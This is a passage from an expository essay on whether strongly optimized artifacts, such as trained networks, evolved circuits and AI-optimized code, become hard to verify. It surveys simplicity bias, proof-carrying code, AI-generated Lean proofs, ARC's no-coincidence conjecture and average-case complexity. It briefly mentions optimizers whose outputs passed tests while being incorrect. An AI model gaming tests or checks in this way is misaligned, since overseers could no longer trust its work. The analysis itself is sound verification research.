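The model assumes that the correlation seen among ordinary artifacts continues up to the top scores. A small change to the model shows how badly this assumption can fail. The correlation stays at −0.5, so higher scores usually go with faster verification, but one artifact in 100,000 now belongs to a special group whose members all score 6 and take a million times as long to verify as a typical artifact.

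This group changes the overall correlation by less than 0.001, and a researcher who times 1,000 random artifacts has a 99% chance of meeting none of its members. But a million candidates contain about ten of them on average. The chance that even one of the ordinary candidates scores above 6 is about one in a thousand, so the winner almost always comes from the group. The researcher expected verification to become 270 times faster and finds it a million times slower. The example is an extremal failure with invented numbers, and no measurement shows that real artifacts include such a group. It shows that a correlation measured on a modest random sample is weak evidence about the result of a very strong search.

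El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether optimizing a measure hurts the true goal depends on how often very large discrepancies between the two occur (the tail of the discrepancy distribution). They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful, and they find that long tails make harm more likely. Normal distributions have thin tails, so a model built on them may understate this risk even when its correlation has the right sign.

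Treating optimization as a choice among independent candidates is another simplification. A training run has no obvious equivalent number of draws, and its designers may retrain if the result proves hard to check. The correlation also depends on the solver. Fravel and colleagues point out that an instance has no running time apart from an algorithm, and that for any single instance, some algorithm stores the answer. They therefore measure hardness relative to a particular solver or to the fastest solver in a group. A search that rewards performance could produce networks that are slow for one verifier and fast for another. A measured correlation therefore describes one combination of source, score and solver, and engineers would have to measure it again after changing any of the three.

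## The view that optimization produces simple artifacts

Searches tend to find simple artifacts, and simple artifacts seem easier to reason about. This gives a general reason to hope that a search's results will be easy to verify, although we can't tell from the strength of the search whether they will be. Experiments support the claim that searches tend to find simple artifacts well. Researchers developed it to explain why trained networks make good predictions and why living things contain so much symmetry. Their studies don't discuss verification, so the step from "simple" to "easy to verify" is an inference.

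### Many settings, few functions

The argument starts from the fact that many settings of an artifact's parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, a unit might have two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if vx + wy + c is above 0 and 0 otherwise. If v, w and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, the 27 possible settings compute only 13 different functions.

| Function | Number of settings that compute it |
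| --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of the 11 others, such as "x and y" | 1 |

A random setting gives a constant function 59% of the time, although only two of the 13 functions are constant, because many settings produce the same constant function. When c is −1, for instance, the output is 0 for every x and y unless v and w are both 1. Only one setting produces the function "x and y".

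Behaviours quickly become rarer as they require particular values for more of an artifact's bits. Suppose that 100 bits specify an artifact. About one setting in a million produces a behaviour that requires particular values for 20 of them, but only about one in 10^18 produces a behaviour that requires particular values for 60.

Computer scientists express this in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with a monkey typing at random on a typewriter with M keys. The monkey types the 1,000-digit string 010101… with probability 1/M^1000. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce the same string by typing the 21 characters `print "01" 500 times;`, and the probability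 rises to 1/M^21.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied this reasoning to neural networks. Their *parameter-function map* is the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights the function that the network then computes. If someone draws the weights at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f obeys

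P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The estimate is necessary because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The bound applies to maps that are themselves simple to describe and that send many settings to the same function. Since it is only an upper limit, it makes each complex function rare without guaranteeing that any simple function is common. Valle Pérez and his co-authors acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that a map is biased, so they measured the bias.

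### What random networks compute

They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew up to 10^10 random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a curve on which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, the second most common half as often, the third a third as often, and so on.

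If that curve continues through all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since 10^10 draws can cover only about the first ten orders of magnitude. The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how much the list of 128 outputs can be compressed by using its repeated patterns. Other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

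This is not enough to determine what a random network will usually compute, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found that in standard networks the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels the growth in their number. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), it would not cancel that growth, and functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

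The 2018 study could not show that simplicity bias, rather than some other feature of the networks, made them predict well, because the bias was hard to vary in ReLU networks. Mingard and colleagues instead used units with a different response curve, tanh, for which a wider spread of random starting weights weakens the bias. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance on the test examples.

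When the target was simple, the strongly biased networks predicted the remaining outputs much better than the weakly biased ones. The strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones usually learned a more complex one. Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions still dominated because there were so many more of them.

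### From random weights to trained ones

These results apply to optimization only if training finds functions in roughly the same proportions as random draws do. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that it does, with training landing almost evenly across the settings that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues cite a later comparison that supports this as a first approximation for many datasets and network designs, and they found close agreement in their own small system.

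This view counters the worry that selection makes rare artifacts common. Among functions that fit the data equally well, training will mostly return those that many parameter settings compute. If few settings computed the function of a slow-to-verify network, training would rarely produce it, even if it scored perfectly.

The reply is weaker when a task requires a complex function. With more training examples, training is likely to find functions whose complexity is closer to the target's. Networks can even memorize images with random labels, and Valle Pérez and colleagues note that this takes not much longer than learning the correct ones. The bias therefore favours the simpler of the functions that fit, but the result can still be complex. If people use stronger optimization on harder tasks, the resulting functions may well become more complex.

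It is also unclear whether the findings extend to larger networks. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects, although they could not calculate all the probabilities. They think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that the training algorithm introduces. Those biases may not favour simplicity.

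### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

Evolution is a second test, because it also searches by changing a description and keeping what scores well. Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of *polyominoes*, flat shapes made of square tiles. Each genome was a string of bits that specified up to 16 kinds of tile and which of their edges stick together. A shape scored higher the closer it came to having 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 possible shapes with 16 tiles scored the same.

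Of those shapes, 17 have the highest symmetry, meaning they look the same after a quarter turn. They make up about one in a million of the possible shapes, but about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. The score gave them no advantage over the other 16-tile shapes, but many more genomes produce them, so they appeared more often for selection to act on. A sample of 10^8 random genomes predicted quite closely how often each shape would take over. The relation between simplicity and frequency also held when the researchers gave every shape a random score, so modest differences in fitness did not remove it.

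Real molecules show a similar pattern. In a collection of 34,287 protein complexes, the most common arrangements need few distinct binding surfaces. An RNA strand 30 units long can fold in about 3 million ways, but a database of natural strands contained only 17,603 of these folds. The common folds in the database tended to be compressible, and their frequencies had a correlation of 0.71 with their frequencies in random sequences. In a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 adjustable parameters, the curve that matches natural yeast was the simplest one found and the one that random parameters produced most often.

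Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the finding to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins used as a simplified model of how bodies develop, but cautions that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find. Still, the pattern is broad enough that we should expect some bias in most searches where many descriptions lead to the same result.

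### Proteins that fold quickly

Protein folding is closer to verification because it involves a known hard problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which researchers usually take to be the one with the lowest free energy. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* notes that finding this shape for an arbitrary chain is NP-complete, and that NP-completeness describes the worst case. Random chains are difficult too. According to *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, artificial chains with random sequences generally do not settle into a unique shape, while natural proteins unfolded by heat often refold easily.

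Bryngelson and Wolynes (*Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, 1987) modelled protein folding with the theory of spin glasses, disordered magnets in which the forces between atoms conflict. Physicists call this conflict *frustration*. A frustrated protein chain has many shapes whose energy no small movement can lower, and it can get stuck in any of them before it reaches the shape with the lowest energy. Bryngelson and Wolynes proposed that natural proteins have minimal frustration, so that shapes resembling the final one also tend to have low energy. The possible shapes then form a rough funnel with the final shape at the bottom, and small movements that lower the energy lead the chain towards it.

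Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, thinks proteins probably evolved specifically to avoid these traps, because an organism that relies on an unpredictable protein is at a disadvantage. He mentions prions (misfolding proteins that can cause disease) as an exception. He adds that if someone engineered a protein to encode a hard 3-SAT instance, there would be no particular reason for it to fold as quickly or reliably as natural proteins do.

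Proteins are a counterexample to any claim that strong optimization must lead to hard instances. Random chains fold badly, and billions of years of selection produced chains that fold well. But organisms needed proteins that fold, so selection directly favored chains that fold easily. The polyominoes, by contrast, became symmetric without any reward for symmetry.

The nearest equivalent in verification is a hardware designer who refines a circuit until the solver succeeds. Training a network only for accuracy does not reward it for being easy to verify. Developers can add terms to the score that favour simpler networks, and some networks trained this way are faster to verify, but the protein example is no reason to expect the same benefit from an accuracy score alone.

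### A circuit that used more than its logic

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) shows how a search can produce a small artifact that nobody can analyse in the usual way. Thompson used a reconfigurable chip, a grid of cells whose logic and connections software can set. He used evolution to choose the 1,800 bits that configured a corner of 10 by 10 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is hard without a clock, because the tones repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond, while a cell responds within a few billionths of a second.

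Thompson started with 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the real chip and measured how far its average output differed between the tones. The better configurations had more offspring, with random changes. At first, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to perform the task perfectly, and he stopped after 5,000. The run took two to three weeks.

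Thompson then fixed cells at constant values, one at a time, and kept each change that didn't reduce performance. He was left with 32 cells that he could not fix without making the circuit worse. Some of them had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit, although the output of that cell's logic was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. He concluded that the result was "not a digital system", even though it ran on a digital chip.

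Engineers normally verify a circuit like this in a digital model, where each cell receives 0s and 1s and computes a logical function of them. In that model, a cell without a path to the output cannot affect the output, so a verifier could delete it before starting. Thompson did not attempt a formal proof, but any proof in the digital model would have missed the physical effects the circuit relied on. The circuit could therefore behave differently on the chip even if the verifier was sound.

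The digital model works for ordinary circuits because designers follow rules that keep it accurate. Thompson explains that they divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact and build up in layers, because nobody could design with the full physics in mind. His search followed no such rules and scored circuits only on their output voltage, so the resulting circuit depended on its surroundings. It worked over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during evolution, but made small errors outside that range. When he moved the best configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance there.

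Thompson proposed evaluating each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. That would penalize circuits that exploit the quirks of one chip, though a circuit could still exploit physical effects that all the chips share.

The circuit may be consistent with simplicity bias. Thompson thinks evolution may have favoured its small size, because this kind of evolution tends to favour circuits that random changes rarely harm, and a circuit with fewer essential cells has fewer places where a change can do harm. This is close to the counting argument, since changing the unimportant cells gives many configurations with the same behaviour. The search may well have favoured a compact circuit, as the argument predicts, but the one it found was outside the model that a verifier would use.

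### Simple behaviour and easy proofs

Measurements of simplicity bias in neural networks concern a network's behaviour, such as how compressible its list of outputs is, but a verifier has to work from the weights. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0, yet the relaxation described earlier cannot prove it. The redundancy behind simplicity bias makes this mismatch likely. If a large share of all weight settings compute the same simple function, most of those settings are irregular lists of numbers that do not reveal how simple the function is.

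The experiments with seven inputs could not have revealed a hard verification problem, because a verifier can check any property of the outputs on those inputs by trying all 128 combinations, however complicated the function is. Verification becomes hard when there are too many possible inputs to try, as with images. For images, Mingard and colleagues estimated complexity by the density of decision boundaries, the places where a small change to the image alters the network's answer. A network with fewer boundaries near its images should be robust on more of them, but proving that robustness may still take a long time.

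A short description of the whole instance, weights included, would not guarantee a quick proof either, since theorems show that instances with short descriptions can be hard. Johnston and colleagues mention a related issue, *logical depth*, which is the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. They leave open how the bias towards simplicity changes in systems where that time is long.

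The networks of Mingard and colleagues would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train networks with strong and weak simplicity biases on the same data, choose pairs that predict equally well, and time a verifier on both. If the strongly biased networks were consistently faster to verify, simplicity bias would be evidence about how long proofs take as well as how networks behave.

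## The view that the producer should supply the proof

The producer of an artifact often knows why it works. A programmer who leaves out a range check usually has a reason to think the number is in range, and a verifier given only the finished code has to rediscover that reason. One answer to hard instances is to make the producer write the reason down as a proof, and to reject any artifact without one. The recipient then only has to check the proof, which can be quick even if finding it took months. On this view, it doesn't matter if strong optimization finds artifacts that are slow to verify, because nobody would accept them without a proof.

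### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this arrangement for operating systems, and Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives the details. Some application code runs much faster inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but the kernel has no reason to trust it. A digital signature shows who wrote the code, but even trusted people make mistakes. Proof-carrying code works as follows:

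1. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and what must hold when the code starts and finishes.
2. The producer writes the code and gives each loop an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every round.
3. A fixed procedure goes through the instructions once and turns them, with the invariants and the policy, into a logical formula. If the formula is provable, the code obeys the policy.
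4. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
5. The consumer computes the formula again from the code that arrived and checks that the attached proof proves it.
6. If the check succeeds, the consumer can run the code any number of times without monitoring it.

Necula's example is a hand-optimized machine-code program that adds the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. Before reading an entry, the program tests whether the list is empty. Under the policy, the address of a non-empty list is safe to read, so the proof can use the test to justify the read. Without the invariant, a verifier would have to find one itself, which Necula describes as very difficult in general.

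The consumer needs to trust only the policy, the procedure that produces the formula, and the proof checker, whose core fits in a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy. Requiring a proof can make programs faster. Necula and Lee wrote packet filters, which select the network traffic an application receives, in machine code with proofs attached. The filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a safe interpreted language.

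Necula doubted that people could prove finished programs of realistic size in this way. He expected more from compilers that start with a proof about the source program and transform the proof together with the code, so that no one has to find a new proof at the end.

### Circuits that lose their history

Chip designers face a similar problem. After software makes a circuit they have described smaller or faster, someone has to confirm that it still behaves like the original. The software can replace a block of logic with another that computes the same function (*resynthesis*). It can also move registers, which store a bit from one clock tick to the next, across logic gates (*retiming*).

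Suppose two registers store the bits a and b, and an AND gate combines their contents. Retiming can put the gate first and store its result in a single register. Both circuits output "a and b" one tick later. But the original circuit has four possible states and the new one has two, so a checker can't match the registers one to one. After many rounds of retiming and resynthesis, the two circuits may have no internal parts that visibly correspond. Jiang and Brayton proved that checking their equivalence is PSPACE-hard if the history of the changes is lost. Knowing that the software used only these two operations doesn't make the worst case easier.

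If the optimizer records its changes, checking becomes much easier. A checker can confirm an entry such as "moved two registers forward across this AND gate" by looking at that one gate, so a thousand entries need a thousand small checks. The record is therefore a certificate, and the optimizer can write it as it works. Designers can also restrict the optimizer to changes that leave the registers in place, which lets a checker compare one block of logic at a time, but they then give up any gains from retiming.

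AI systems now optimize both hardware and software, and some rely on automatic checkers while others supply proofs. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the hardware systems AutoGate and Ares use commercial equivalence checkers, while CktFormalizer proves equivalence in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For software, it reports that the automatic checker Alive2 accepts only 38.2% of the test programs of LLM-Vectorizer, a system that rewrites code for speed. The other rewrites may be wrong, or they may be correct but Alive2 can't confirm them.

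A trained network's history is not a certificate of this kind. Each step in the circuit's record preserves the circuit's behaviour, so the record proves that the last version matches the first. Training steps, however, are meant to change the network's behaviour, so a complete log of them would show where the weights came from without proving anything about the network's outputs over a range of inputs.

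### Software that arrives with proofs

Writing proofs took so much work that this approach was long limited to a few critical systems. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the engineers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. Language models have greatly reduced this effort. ImperialViolet wrote a decoder for the Zstandard compression format in Lean and asked models to prove four properties of a table that the decoder uses, including that no entry leads outside the table. Several models proved all four in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription.

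Models have also produced much longer proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line correctness proof for CertiRocq, a verified compiler, which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model helped produce in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the same author several months by hand. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert, directing many AI agents in parallel, moved the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean in about six weeks. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents, only three gave technical direction. Models later reduced running times while keeping the compiler's correctness theorem.

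Individual proofs can be quick and cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in a public benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Its authors, who verify code for customers, don't yet know how well this carries over to customers' code, where someone has to write the properties from scratch. Proofs also still take most of the effort. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) reports that the coding agent that built the compiler spent the overwhelming majority of its time searching for proofs.

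These proofs cover only what the theorems state. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the theorem for an AI-written Lean version of the compression library zlib. It states that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for any input smaller than 1,024 megabytes. A program that stored its input without compressing it could satisfy the same theorem.

### Optimizing a program and proving it

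Ye and colleagues gave AI agents a slow program and asked for a faster one, with a Lean proof that the two return the same result on every valid input. The slow program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, and the agent can't gain speed by dropping behaviour that a written specification omitted. Tests give much weaker protection. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimization system had accepted.

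Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 short functions. Most gains were small, with a median speedup of 1.12 times across all 189, but some were very large. One function finds the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked from a list in order. The original tries both taking and skipping each element, so a rising list of 30 numbers leads to about a billion branches. The agent's version stores intermediate results in a table and needs fewer than 500 look-ups for the same list. In the study's timings, it ran more than 4,000 times faster.

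The proof was harder than the rewrite because the two programs organize the work differently. The original keeps track of the remaining list and the last number taken, while the rewrite uses a table indexed by position in the list. The agent proved a lemma that connects each table look-up to the original's answer, for every remaining part of the list and every preceding number. Strong optimization did not prevent a proof here, because the agent could explain why its shortcut worked.

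The results include only rewrites that agents proved, so the number of faster ones they abandoned is unknown. Ye and colleagues warn that a correct and fast program may be too difficult for an agent to prove within its budget. After a failed attempt, the agent also can't tell whether the program is wrong or the proof is merely incomplete. They suggest running the same agents with and without the proof requirement to measure what is lost by requiring proofs.

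### The price of refusing

Current proof tools already make programs much slower. Few real applications exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. Proved rewrites then made 17 translated applications about 12% faster on average, but they still ran at only about a seventh of the speed of the originals. The translation caused nearly all of this slowdown, since the applications were even slower before the rewrites. Similarly, ImperialViolet's decoder is ten times slower than the standard one. The author tried to avoid this by proving that fast machine code matches the Lean version, but neither the author nor several models could do so for anything larger than tiny functions.

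The slowdown may shrink with better tools. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) developed code and proof together for distributed systems, and their programs ran up to three times faster than published verified ones. That comparison doesn't include unverified systems, so it doesn't show how much the proofs still slow programs down.

The translation also limits what the proofs guarantee. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed about 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. A proof that the optimized version matches the translation therefore doesn't show that it matches the original program.

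A proof requirement also makes a search favour artifacts that are easy to prove correct. Before models could prove ImperialViolet's table correct, they had to change the code that builds it, because the code's style made proofs difficult. Necula points out that a producer can add run-time checks, which make the proof easier but slow the program down. The requirement therefore answers the worry that optimization favours artifacts that are hard to prove correct, but the consumer loses any extra performance the unproved artifacts offered.

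The approach works least well when the producer has no explanation to write down. Thompson's evolutionary search produced a working circuit but no account of how it worked, and training a network for accuracy produces only weights. The producer then has to solve the same coNP-complete problem that the consumer wanted to avoid. The producer may have more time and has to solve it only once, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify. But refusing every unproved artifact could still exclude the most capable ones.

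### Does a short explanation always exist?

If NP and coNP differ, some artifacts have a property but no short proof of it. Such an artifact might still have a short explanation that makes the property plausible. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this possibility into a mathematical conjecture. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, one would expect an explanation.

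The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn different inputs into different outputs. Each circuit reads and returns 3n bits. The property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them would. The chance that none did would be about e^(−1024), or one in 10^445.

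A circuit with this property therefore probably has some structure that explains it. The circuit that flips every bit has the property, for example, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that reads a circuit together with an *advice string* and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
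- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the verifier accept.

The advice string serves as a certificate by pointing the verifier to the explanation. Random tests could not replace it, because for n = 100, an input ending in zeros has only about a one in 10^30 chance of revealing the failure, even in a typical circuit that lacks the property.

The 99% condition is weaker than soundness because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Any formula with n variables can be turned into a circuit that reads an assignment and two more blocks of n bits. The circuit flips the last block if the assignment makes the formula false, and otherwise changes nothing. A last block of zeros stays zero exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so the circuit has the property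 only if no assignment satisfies the formula. A sound verifier with short advice strings would therefore give short proofs that formulas have no satisfying assignment.

The Center gives an example of the errors that the weaker condition allows. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any discernible pattern. The first n bits then don't affect whether an input violates the property. Among the settings of the other 2n bits, 2^n end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. On average, one of these settings violates the property, and the chance that none does is about 37%. The verifier has to accept every circuit that has the property, so the Center expects the untouched bits alone to be enough for acceptance. The verifier would then also accept the other 63% of such circuits, which lack the property.

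Such circuits are rare among random ones, so these errors are compatible with the 99% condition. But a producer who searches for circuits that the verifier accepts isn't drawing at random and could find many of them. So even if the conjecture is true, these advice strings might give little protection against strong optimization. The conjecture is also only about whether the strings exist, and a producer might have no practical way to find them.

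The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, although someone might still find a verifier that works. If the conjecture is false, the Center says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. The Center's work has since moved to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows, as its *Competing with sampling* explains.

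### The version for neural networks

In October 2025, Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Each network has n inputs, n outputs, n units per layer and a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of n. A network has the property if none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. As before, for every network with the property, the verifier must accept some short advice string, and for 99% of networks with random weights, it must reject every string. Only the 99% condition is about random networks, so if the conjecture is true, any trained network of this shape that has the property also has a short advice string that the verifier accepts.

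The networks use tanh units because the property can be a striking coincidence only if different inputs give nearly independent outputs. Using an approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that outputs are nearly independent exactly when the units' response curve is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because its output is never negative. In deep random ReLU networks, the outputs for different inputs become more and more alike. Shifting the ReLU curve down by about 0.4 brings its average to zero, so it then meets the condition.

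The property may still be too common for the conjecture to work as stated. If the outputs were fully independent, each of the 2^n inputs would have a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an all-negative output. A random network would then have one such input on average, and about 37% of networks would have none. A verifier that accepts all of that 37% can't reject 99% of random networks. This estimate is rough because Dunbar and Aaronson prove only approximate independence. A stricter property would avoid the problem, such as requiring that no input make even the first half of the outputs all negative.

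Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. If the original conjecture is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure people can detect. If it is false, they think inscrutable circuits may be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models.

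## How much work it takes to produce a hard instance

Hard instances cause trouble only if something produces them. The worst-case theorems guarantee that such instances exist, but not that anyone can find one in a reasonable time. A training run, like any other search, has limited computing power. If finding hard instances took too much computation, even strong optimization would almost never reach them.

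### Heuristica

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, describes a possible world somewhat like this, called *Heuristica*, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every efficient source of instances. An efficient source, or *samplable distribution*, is a randomized program that outputs instances in polynomial time. The theory needs this restriction because of a result by Leonid Levin, cited by Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) in *Average-Case Complexity*. Levin's result is that if any source is allowed, there is one for which doing well on average is as difficult as solving every instance.

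Impagliazzo imagines a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Gauss with a problem he can't solve. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem grows with the time spent thinking it up. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month.

Levin's definition of "easy on average" requires that the share of instances on which the algorithm takes more than T steps be at most p(n)/T^c, where p is a polynomial in the instance's length n and c is a positive constant. If p(n) = n and c = 1/2, at most one in 10,000 instances of length 100 takes more than 10^12 steps. Someone drawing instances at random would then need at least 10,000 draws on average to find one.

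In Heuristica, this also limits what selection can do. If the score is quick to compute, drawing a million candidates and keeping the best is itself an efficient source, about a million times slower than a single draw. On a typical winner, a verifier suited to that source would take longer by at most a fixed power of a million, even if artifacts that are slow to verify always score highest. This bound is of little use if the power is large, since the cube of a million is 10^18.

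Impagliazzo gives two reasons why Heuristica could be much worse than a world where P = NP. One is that solving a problem often leads to another problem. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up. A problem that took time T to find takes 2T to solve. The problem its solution leads to has taken 3T to find, so it takes 6T to solve, and the one after that takes 18T. The tenth problem takes almost 40,000T.

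The other reason concerns optimized circuits. Chip designers want the smallest circuit that computes a given function. If P = NP, they could use a fast algorithm both to check whether a circuit computes the function and to find the smallest one that does. In Heuristica, the checker would work on most circuits. But the smallest circuits seem to take exponential time to find, so they could be among the rare instances on which it fails. Impagliazzo suggests this as a possibility but does not prove it.

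### If cryptography works

Hard instances take much less work to produce if *one-way functions* exist. They are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Grouse can pick an input x, compute f(x), and ask Gauss for any input that gives the same output. This takes him very little time, Gauss can't find an answer, and Grouse can reveal x at the end of the lesson.

A producer could use the same trick against a verifier. They pick x, compute y = f(x), and build a circuit that outputs 1 if f(input) equals y and 0 otherwise. The property "the output is never 1" fails at x, but finding a violation means inverting f. The producer only has to compute f once and write down the circuit, while a sound verifier would run out of time without accepting the circuit.

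Impagliazzo distinguishes five worlds in all:

| World | Do hard instances exist? | Can someone produce them cheaply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | No, because P = NP or nearly so | No |
| Heuristica | Yes | No |
| Pessiland | Yes | Yes, but not together with their solutions |
| Minicrypt | Yes | Yes, with their solutions |
| Cryptomania | Yes | Yes, and strangers can also agree on a secret in public |

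In Pessiland, Grouse could give Gauss a problem that Gauss couldn't solve, but Grouse couldn't solve it either. Similarly, a producer in Pessiland could make an artifact that stalls a verifier, but might not know whether the artifact has the property being verified.

Nobody has proved which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in. He thinks Cryptomania is the closest, because as far as anyone knows the RSA encryption scheme is secure, but he calls the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". If one-way functions exist, then some efficient source produces hard instances, but no one has derived such a source from P ≠ NP alone. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that a broad class of proofs can't derive one unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

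### Using a solver to find its own failures

In Heuristica, each source may still need a different algorithm. A single solver that does well on every efficient source would be more convenient, because engineers would never have to ask where an instance came from. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, call a world with such a solver Super-Heuristica and show that it almost certainly does not exist. BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. If BPP does not contain all of NP, then every polynomial-time algorithm for SAT often errs on some samplable distribution.

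The proof uses the solver to find its own failures. It is simplest for a deterministic solver S that either finds a satisfying assignment or returns "don't know", which is how Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, presents it:

1. Take the statement "some formula of length n is satisfiable, but S returns 'don't know' on it".
2. Translate this statement into a SAT formula Φ. This is possible because the statement has a short certificate, namely the missed formula with an assignment that satisfies it. A checker can test the assignment and run S, which is fast.
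3. Run S on Φ.
4. If S returns "don't know", output Φ. If S finds a satisfying assignment for Φ, read the missed formula from it and output that formula.

If P and NP differ, S misses formulas of infinitely many lengths. Whenever it misses one of length n, Φ is satisfiable, and running S on Φ gives the producer a formula that S misses. That formula is Φ itself if S returns "don't know", and it is contained in S's answer if S succeeds.

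If a solver only answers yes or no, Gutfreund and his co-authors first turn it into one that searches for an assignment by fixing the variables one at a time. After a "yes" on a formula, they set the next variable to false and then to true, and run the solver on both resulting formulas. If it answers "no" to both, at least one of its three answers is wrong, because any satisfying assignment must make the variable either false or true. The procedure therefore produces up to three formulas, at least one of which the solver gets wrong, but doesn't identify which.

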